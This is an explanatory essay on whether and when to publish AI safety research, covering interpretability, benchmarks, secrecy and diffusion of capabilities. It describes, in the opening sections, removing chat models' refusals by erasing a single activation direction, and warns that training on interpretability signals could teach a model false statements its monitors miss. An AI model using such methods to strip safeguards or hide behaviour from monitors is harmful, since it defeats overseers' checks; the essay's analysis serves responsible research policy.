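Safety research has already helped improve the design of a language model. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will come next. If a text has mentioned "Joliot-Curie" once, an induction head helps the model complete the name the next time "Joliot" appears. Later that year, a team including Dan Fu and Tri Dao at Stanford was trying to improve state space models, which process long texts with less computation than transformers but wrote worse. The team used a simple test of the induction-head ability to find out what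 these models lacked, then designed a layer called H3 that passed it. A small model that combined H3 with two ordinary transformer layers predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size.

Dao and Albert Gu used a similar test for Mamba, a successor they published in December 2023. By 2025 NVIDIA was replacing most of the attention layers in some of its models with Mamba layers, and reported that these models ran up to three times as fast as comparable transformers. So an interpretability finding contributed to a stronger architecture, though probably only a little. The Stanford team also used an older memory test that exposed much the same weakness, so someone would likely have noticed the problem without Anthropic's paper.

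A finding from 2024 had a more direct effect. Andy Arditi, Neel Nanda and others found that in each of 13 open-weight chat models, refusing a harmful request depended on a single direction in the model's internal activity. When they erased that direction, the models mostly stopped refusing. Hobbyists soon published versions of popular models with the refusals removed, and in late 2025 a free program called Heretic automated the process. Anyone could already remove the safeguards by retraining a model on a few examples, so Arditi and his colleagues had argued that their paper added little risk. But their method was cheaper and needed no examples of harmful answers.

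Interpretability has not transformed model design more broadly. In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said that fully reverse-engineering networks was no longer its main aim, because progress had been disappointing. But researchers are starting to use interpretability tools in training. In early 2026 the start-up Goodfire reported that it had cut a model's false statements by about half by using signals from inside the model as a reward. This improves the product, but it could also train a model to make false statements that don't show up in the signals researchers monitor. Rewarding a model's chain of thought carries a similar risk.

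### Benchmarks that measure general ability

Safety researchers often show progress by raising scores on a benchmark. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether such scores reflect anything besides general ability. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results of a dozen ordinary tests, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one capability score. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between the models on those tests. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

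| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for experiments on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, for experiments on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
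| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding social bias | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −66.8% |

The average correlation between ordinary capability tests was 67.5 per cent, so the first five benchmarks in the table behave like additional capability tests. A lab could raise its scores on all five by training a larger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

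A safety benchmark can also become a target for capability research. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions written so that people could practise supervising models that knew more than they did. Labs soon began to quote GPQA scores when they launched new models. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent in 2023, and the best models had passed 90 per cent by the end of 2025.

The study is limited as evidence about research itself, because its 26 models ranged from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred billion, and larger models do better at most things. The correlations show that capability raises the safety scores, but not that a technique for raising a safety score makes a model more capable. Ren and colleagues also describe the sycophancy correlation as low, although at −66.8 per cent it is strongly negative, meaning that more capable models tended to score worse. Such a benchmark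 is a good choice for a researcher who worries about helping capabilities, because nobody can raise scores on it just by building a bigger model.

### How cheaper safety can lead to more risk

Safety research that doesn't make AI more capable may still fail to make the world safer. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, but a few years later the companies' systems are as risky as before.

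In 2022, Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three colleagues built a model that explains how this could happen. It relies on risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. For example, a cyclist with a helmet may ride a little faster. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, the extra risk-taking usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, but competition between AI companies can cancel all of it.

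A simplified version shows the steps:

1. A developer chooses a performance level, *P*. The chance of disaster is *k* × *P*, where *k* is the danger that comes with each unit of performance.
2. Competition pushes the developer to raise *P* until the chance of disaster reaches *r*, the most it will accept. It therefore chooses *P* = *r*/*k*.
3. Safety research halves *k*. The developer doubles *P*, and the chance of disaster is still *r*.
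4. Eventually *P* reaches a performance boundary, *B*, beyond which further improvement is too expensive. From then on, lowering *k* lowers the risk.

The chance of disaster is *r* or *k* × *B*, whichever is smaller. The table uses invented numbers, with the boundary at 100.

| Danger per unit of performance | Cautious developer (accepts a 10% risk) | Careless developer (accepts a 40% risk) |
|---|---|---|
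| 0.4% | Performance 25, risk 10% | Performance 100, risk 40% |
| 0.2% | Performance 50, risk 10% | Performance 100, risk 20% |
| 0.1% | Performance 100, risk 10% | Performance 100, risk 10% |
| 0.05% | Performance 100, risk 5% | Performance 100, risk 5% |

When competition cancels the whole benefit like this, a safety discovery lowers the risk only if the developer is already at the performance boundary or the discovery is large enough to take it past that point. Surprisingly, a modest discovery does the most good when a careless developer uses it, because that developer was already building the most powerful system it could and cannot trade the extra safety for performance.

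In Trager and colleagues' full model, a safety discovery can even increase the risk, but Modeling Cooperation calls this highly unlikely in practice. The discovery would have to work at every level of performance, and the race would need a particular rule for who wins. Outside the model, a discovery might increase the risk more simply, by persuading managers that they have solved the problem, so that they unknowingly accept a larger risk than before. A 10 per cent chance of disaster may also be worse when the system is four times as powerful.

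Real labs probably go about as far as they can in some decisions and hold back in others. They train models about as large as their chips and money allow, so a safer training method should reduce the danger at that stage. But safety concerns can limit what they release. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over such concerns, and a new safeguard could let it resume sooner. RLHF may also have made labs comfortable releasing models they would otherwise have kept back.

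Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, observe that designers are more likely to include safety features that cost less. That is a good reason to share such features, but a developer can adopt one and then use the added safety to build something more powerful. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes an opposing effect, in which a developer spends more on safety as it becomes more capable, if each further gain in capability is worth less to it than the last. This effect is weaker because the developer's advances also spread to its rivals.

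### When publication helps defenders

Some people will use published research to do harm deliberately, and others will use it to stop them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tried to work out which side gains more. They were responding to a dispute that began in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news. Both sides drew on computer security, OpenAI for the idea of staged release and its critics for arguments in favor of openness. Two master's students at Brown University built their own version of the model to show that the delay was futile.

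Publication helps attackers most if they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. It helps less with a leading intelligence agency, which may already know it, or a complete amateur, who may not understand it. Publishing code or model weights along with the idea makes it usable by less skilled attackers. Defenders gain most if the knowledge is new to them, an effective fix exists and they can spread the fix easily.

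Software flaws often meet these conditions. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Researchers therefore tend to warn the software's maker first and publish later. Nuclear engineering is very different, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete solution was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

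Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be less like software and more like the locks, because AI can exploit social habits. Criminals had already stolen money by imitating a chief executive's voice over the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no company can send out an update that changes this. Software that detects fake voices or text might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and few people want a program listening to all their calls. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They considered only security, so a paper that harms it might still have enough other benefits to be worth publishing.

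Their main analysis concerns deliberate misuse, but careless developers matter just as much for safety research. In an appendix, they point out that researchers can deal with accidents by fixing the technology itself, and can delay publication until the fix is ready. Some safety research is therefore more like a software patch. Such fixes work less well for open-weight models because nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded, which is why the refusal finding is hard to defend against.

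Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make. This is a fair challenge to Christiano and the refusal team, whose arguments rested partly on what others would do or could already do. But withholding a result protects nobody if others soon publish it anyway, so it still matters how soon they would find it.

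In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya argue that disagreements about openness often come from different beliefs about how the harm from misuse compares with the harm from secrecy, how well withholding research works, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. The third belief has changed most since the GPT-2 dispute, when the main worry was fake text, because AI agents have since broken into companies by themselves.

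### METR's redacted assessment

Evidence about how dangerous AI is becoming can itself be hazardous, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR based its analysis on about 11 weeks of access to internal data. METR also interviewed about 15 staff and saw the scores of unreleased models, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

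METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR also reported finding no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, but Anthropic removed the supporting analysis.

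Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is plausible, since a list of the methods that sped up Anthropic's research would be useful to any rival. But a company that didn't care about safety would also want to hide its best methods, and outsiders cannot tell whether each cut was made for safety or commercial advantage. The cuts also left the idea hazard in place, because every rival now knows that using AI for research can probably produce a large speed-up.

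The agreement did give METR some protection, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its own findings depended on the missing evidence. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR could hardly have checked this without some access to the private data. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment, which would show the evidence to people who could act on it, without publishing it to rival labs.

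### A test to apply before publishing

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, recommend that labs complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing, and set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a similar worksheet for individual safety papers. A researcher with neither could start with five questions:

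1. **What would a developer who doesn't care about safety gain from this?** If the method also makes models more capable or cheaper to run, measure that gain separately from the safety gain.
2. **Who could use it but couldn't have discovered it?** Think about careless developers as well as criminals, and ask whether you would want everyone with a similar finding to publish it.
3. **Can anyone fix the problem it reveals?** Check whether the fix would reach models that people have already downloaded.
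4. **What will developers do with the added safety?** They may use it to release a more powerful system sooner.
5. **Would a smaller release do?** The people who can fix a problem may need the details before anyone else does, and other readers may need only the result.

If the answers are unclear, it makes sense to wait, because a researcher can publish later but can't take a paper back. Wasil and colleagues suggest storing such findings in a private archive that records their dates, so that the discoverer can still get credit. Breit's committee made a similar arrangement for physicists in 1940.

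This test would have given mixed results for the refusal finding. People could already remove safeguards by retraining a model, so the finding gave attackers only a cheaper method, but nobody could fix the models already released. The researchers might reasonably have warned the models' developers first and published the result without the code, though a capable hobbyist could probably have written that code within weeks.

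## How long does withheld knowledge stay withheld?

A lab that withholds a dangerous finding gains only the time until somebody else has it. Three years may be long enough for people to fix whatever the finding puts at risk, but if a rival finds the same thing in three weeks, the lab has given up outside help for almost nothing. Nobody has good figures on how long single findings stay withheld. The nearest substitute is how long the abilities of the best models take to reach other developers, which several groups measure.

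### The lag in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score. By that score, the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by four to seven months between January and late May 2026, depending on how the lag is measured. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no model was clearly better. That date was four months earlier on average. The lag grew to six months when Epoch stopped allowing for small differences and required the open model to have the higher score. The open models also trailed by an average of 8 points, or roughly seven months of progress, since Epoch finds that the best models gain about 14 points a year.

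The estimated lag depends even more on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on a public mathematics competition, but on a programming test that CAISI had never published, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so private tests are probably the better guide.

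CAISI uses a method borrowed from exam marking to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks each model solves. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 for ability and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. A lag of eight months can therefore mean a large difference in what a model can do.

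Hacking ability matters most for misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four months on short tasks and by nearly seven months on a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate, from October, for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

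| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and best closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Chinese and US models, general ability (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, general ability (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Open-weight and best closed models, hacking (UK AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
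| Open-weight and best closed models, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

People also disagree about the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the gap between American and Chinese models is widening in CAISI's data but holding steady in an index from the company Artificial Analysis. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the gap might have collapsed, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 had done so well in rankings based on which answers people prefer. But a model can write answers people like without being able to do the hardest work. Days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 never gained full control when asked to exploit 41 flaws in browser software, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average.

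All of these estimates count from the date a lab releases a model. But labs test models privately before release and withhold some of their best ones. A finding made with an unreleased model may therefore stay private longer than the table suggests, unless it leaks.

### How knowledge gets out

Knowledge spreads fastest through publication, and even a published fix can help an attacker. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's programmers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Software makers have long relied on getting patches to users before attackers can work out what the patches repair, and this capability gives them less time.

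People carry knowledge when they change jobs. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites research on 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one six years later. That is good evidence against a general brain drain but weaker evidence that secrets are safe, since one person who leaves can reveal them. Staff also move between American labs, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. A contract can stop departing staff from taking documents, but they will still remember which approaches failed, and that alone could save a rival months.

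A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its models linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly this way. Moonshot has credited the model's gains to architectural changes.

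Labs can slow distillation. Sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that better safeguards had helped delay a flagship model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But they also said that Moonshot had switched to copying Google's and Meta's models, so one lab's precautions may achieve little if its competitors take none. Keeping a model inside the company prevents distillation completely, because outsiders cannot collect its answers.

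Withholding knowledge does not prevent its theft. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), a Greek report, relays a Financial Times finding that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. At that level they can withstand ordinary criminals but not foreign intelligence services. Theft can eliminate a lag of months, though probably only for the thief, who also has good reason to keep the knowledge secret.

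### Falling costs

Some capabilities stay with a few developers because nobody else can afford them. This barrier weakens as researchers find ways to train models with less computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect is that a given capability gets cheaper, so poorer developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more capability, so the richest developer moves further ahead in the meantime.

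Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train today, and assume that efficiency gains halve the cost every 8 months. A developer with a budget *B* has to wait

8 × log₂($1 billion / *B*) months.

The table adds a slower halving time for comparison.

| Budget | Wait if the cost halves every 8 months | Wait if it halves every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | None | None |
| $500 million | 8 months | 12 months |
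| $100 million | 27 months | 40 months |
| $10 million | 53 months | 80 months |

By the time a developer with $100 million can train a model that first took $1 billion, $1 billion buys ten times as much effective training as it did at the start. A leader still spending $1 billion therefore finds each new danger first, and has a much stronger model by the time others reach the same danger. That helps if the stronger model can defend against the weaker one.

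Real developers have caught up faster than this. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out under six months later with nearly the same score. If the computing needed halves every 8 months, efficiency alone would have taken 28 months to close that gap. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Moonshot also benefited from other things, such as published research, its own inventions or distillation.

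Using a capability also gets cheaper. UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks that both models always solved. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the DeepSeek model.

### The cryptography secret

Even a lab with perfect security cannot stop others from making the same discovery. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made their discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. They promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates.

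Two rivals discovered similar secrets, apparently within a short time of each other, much as the teams in New York and Paris did with fission in 1939. The discoveries may not be entirely independent, since the companies hire from the same pool of people and build similar models, but a third lab with a comparable model would share those advantages. If the discoveries date from September, for example, a lab four to eight months behind could repeat them between January and May 2027. It might need longer because the models were unreleased, or less time because it now knows there is something to find.

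The companies revealed that a danger exists but hid the details. Saying nothing would have made rediscovery less likely, but few organisations will replace their cryptography early without being told why. The secrecy gives them time to switch to newer standards, already available, which are designed to resist quantum computers and are not affected by the weaknesses. It also has a rough end date, since both companies plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Once a system has switched, an attack on the old method can do much less harm to it, although messages that a spy agency has already recorded might remain exposed.

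This decision applied to particular findings, and Anthropic has treated others differently. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so nobody needed time to replace one before publication.

Whether to keep looking for new attacks is a harder question. The National Security Agency reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, but both appear to be continuing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argue that stopping legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They are probably right, since two labs have just made such discoveries. But a foreign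 intelligence service could steal each new attack from a company whose security was not built to keep such a service out.

### Slowing the spread with chips

A government can slow diffusion without keeping knowledge secret, by making it harder to use. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies responded by renting time on the same chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes.

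A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this renting. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese-headquartered company more computing than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Data centres that share work count as one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing more than the limit must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

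Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. So even if each release caught up as well as before, the average lag would grow by about three months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

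The rule could achieve less in several ways. Lawyers doubt that the government has the authority to impose it, because officials had previously advised that renting out computing was not an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. Huawei's chips may replace some of the lost capacity, and the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether they can sustain long training runs. The limit also leaves room for serious work. At a typical rate of about 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 750 H100s could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in roughly seven months. Reading a paper or downloading a model that somebody else has trained also requires no licence.

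### Using the delay

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should put less effort into preventing the spread of AI capabilities and more into preparing for it. She calls the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and thinks using this time to prepare is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that controlling the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses. They want society to reduce the harm caused by a given amount of spread, for example by fixing vulnerable software before capable hacking models become common.

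Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample, since governments have limited their spread for decades. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, those limits were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and they still took enormous effort. AI's closest equivalent to uranium is chips, but restricting chips does much more to limit who can train a large model than who can use one after its weights are public.

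A buffer helps only if defenders use it. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. In one of ten attempts, the model had completed the whole simulated attack on a company network. Anyone who waited for that assessment had four days to prepare, although defenders could have taken earlier warning from stronger closed models. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) covers an August letter whose signatories urged people to use the "defenders' window" while it lasted. A country can also keep extending its lead without ever using it for safety if it hasn't decided how large a lead is enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could risk slowing down, nobody had a clear answer.

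### Months, years or hardly at all

Labs can hardly hide that something is possible once they have announced it or sold a product that does it. They can hardly withhold methods that a skilled person can work out with few resources on a downloaded model either, such as how to remove its refusals. Much safety research is like this because researchers test their ideas in small experiments on open-weight models. A finding that nobody else is looking for might stay hidden for longer, but its discoverer can't count on that.

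Methods that depend on a frontier model or a frontier lab's private data can probably stay secret for months. Examples include the cryptographic attacks and the details of how Anthropic sped up its research, which it removed from METR's report. A reasonable first guess is four to eight months, longer if the lab keeps the model internal and perhaps no time at all if someone steals it.

Delays of years are plausible when the knowledge is useless without something scarce. German physicists in the Second World War knew their reactor needed heavy water, but they never had enough. In the cost example, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits more than four years even if the leader publishes everything. A hobbyist can't immediately do much with a training recipe that needs a billion dollars' worth of computing, but a rival lab could start on it the same week.

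## What is the case for keeping safety research in a few hands?

Secrecy usually delays the spread of findings by only months, which on its own is a weak reason to confine safety research to a few trusted groups. Supporters of restriction also think a small group can do better research than a scattered field, partly because it can work with models that others aren't allowed to use.

### What a small group can do better

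Small groups are less likely to leak secrets than large ones. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting it out, independently of the others. A group of 20 then has about an 82 per cent chance of keeping the secret for a year, while a group of 500 has less than a 1 per cent chance. Over three years, the smaller group's chance falls to about 55 per cent. These figures exclude theft, and a project that gathers everyone's best work in one place is an obvious target for spies. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, points out that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept hidden from Congress.

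With fewer groups, it is also less likely that the most optimistic one will publish something the rest would have withheld, which is the unilateralist's curse again. But a useful result is more likely to be wrongly withheld, because if only one group has it, nobody else can release it.

Some problems may also need a few unusual people working closely together. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) argued on behalf of MIRI that new concepts often come from small communities. Michael Faraday understood a great deal about electromagnetism through intuitions that he could pass on only in hundreds of pages of notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later reduced them to a few equations. MIRI was then looking for recruits who were "fairly close on research taste", but people who choose colleagues with similar instincts tend to miss the same mistakes.

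Staff at frontier labs can study models that outsiders never see. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was heavily using a system called Model 2 and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If a dangerous behaviour first appears in such a model, only insiders can investigate it. But companies choose to withhold access from outsiders, so this is as much a reason to give more people access as to rely on insiders.

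Finally, a group with nothing to sell can abandon a profitable but dangerous idea, or spend a year on work that no customer would pay for. This argument favours small non-profits over labs, which need revenue, but the argument about access favours labs, because they have frontier models and small non-profits don't.

### MIRI's private research

MIRI, a small non-profit of this kind, tried restriction for several years. In November 2018 its executive director, Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The year before, MIRI had begun a programme to find a replacement for gradient descent, the process of repeated small corrections by which neural networks learn. It wanted a method that people could understand from the start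 and aim at a chosen goal.

Soares gave several reasons for the policy. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas took time that researchers could spend improving them. He also worried about helping capabilities, and could not tell in advance whether a successful theory of alignment would do so. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors cannot grow unnoticed. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and a safety discovery like that would be harmless to share. But the theory might instead resemble probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but helped researchers develop the machine learning that can.

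Another reason was psychological. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas that might be dangerous to publish. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The policy let them explore an idea before worrying about whether to publish it. These reports come from people who hoped the policy would work, but the effect is plausible, and freer thinking would be useful even if none of the ideas turned out to be dangerous.

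Soares expected this to make recruits harder to attract and to judge, limit the criticism that researchers elsewhere could offer, and let donors see less of what they were funding. Outside researchers who cared about the same problems would also find it harder to collaborate, which he called a real drawback.

The available figures show only some of these drawbacks. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three additional research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and predicted a total of six to eight hires by the end of 2019. According to its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, though more than two-thirds of it came from one funder, Open Philanthropy. A new group without MIRI's reputation might struggle to raise money for work it would not show anyone.

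In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research project had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether MIRI had done the work poorly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the programme.

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and in 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities. MIRI explains that it had lost hope of anyone finding a technical solution in time, while the public was taking its warnings more seriously than it had expected. Yudkowsky's article in TIME had been the magazine's most visited page for a week. One staff member disagreed, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and that technical evidence would persuade lab leaders and government advisers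 better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

The record doesn't show that secrecy caused MIRI's failure. MIRI was trying to replace the foundations of modern AI, which would probably have failed in public too, and there is no comparable open project to judge it against. MIRI was also pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals others had published. No one can count the policy's successes either, because there is no record of the dangerous ideas it kept from spreading.

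In this case, privacy and freedom from commercial pressure were not enough to produce results. Privacy may also have had a drawback that Soares did not list. Outside critics might have helped him find out whether the theory or its execution was at fault, but few could examine the details. For the same reason, another group could repeat MIRI's mistakes without knowing it.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

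The problem for Soares was that a single result can help with both safety and capabilities. Bostrom had tried to separate the two in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) by asking what a developer is open about. In the short run, he favoured nearly every kind of openness because it lets more people use existing technology. For the long run, he considered two problems: how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and how to ensure that the people who control it use it for the common good.

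His main long-run worry was a closer race, since the leading developer has a smaller lead if everyone has the same algorithms. Suppose a developer needs six months to build and test its controls after the rest of the AI is finished. With a one-year lead it can do that work and still be ahead, but with a two-month lead it would fall behind a less careful rival. A developer with a small lead would also risk losing it by using a safety measure that makes its AI run much more slowly.

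But secrecy also keeps out critics, which Bostrom suggested harms safety work more than capability work. A team gets less objective feedback on whether its AI is safe than on whether it can do a task, so it can go on wrongly believing the AI is safe for much longer. Outsiders may also care more about safety, since they have less to gain from making the developer's product stronger. If the team is exceptionally altruistic, however, he noted that less conscientious outsiders could dilute its focus on safety.

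| What the developer shares | Main long-run benefit | Main long-run danger | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and known risks | Others can use and improve them | They may reveal other technical secrets | Good, if little else leaks out |
| Goals and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust the project | Little | Generally good |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
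| Science and source code | Outsiders can work on the latest systems | The leader loses its chance to slow down | Good early on, risky near the end |

The last row depends on timing. Research published many years before advanced AI arrives would have spread by then anyway, so a developer might publish at first and stop later. But if it can stop at any time, its openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits. The verdict also depends on whose interests count. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to want openness if it speeds up AI, because nearly 1 per cent of them die each year.

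On this analysis, safety methods are among the last things a developer should keep secret. MIRI's argument applies when sharing them would also reveal other secrets, a case Bostrom allows for. For example, nobody could have published what made models safer in reinforcement learning from human feedback without also publishing what made them more useful. That is a reason to review findings and withhold particular ones, but it doesn't justify keeping everything private by default.

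### One project for the world

A publicly funded international project could have frontier models without commercial pressure. Supporters often cite CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 to share the cost of research few could afford alone. In 2024 Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, proposed a "CERN for AI" in which countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian effort. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis had gone further in 2023 by proposing MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on everyone else.

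The strongest argument for such a project is that, without serious rivals, it could stop to fix a problem discovered late in training, even if the fix took two years. A lab with competitors has to consider them before delaying that long. The project could also bring together safety researchers who now work for competing companies and cannot discuss their employers' models with each other.

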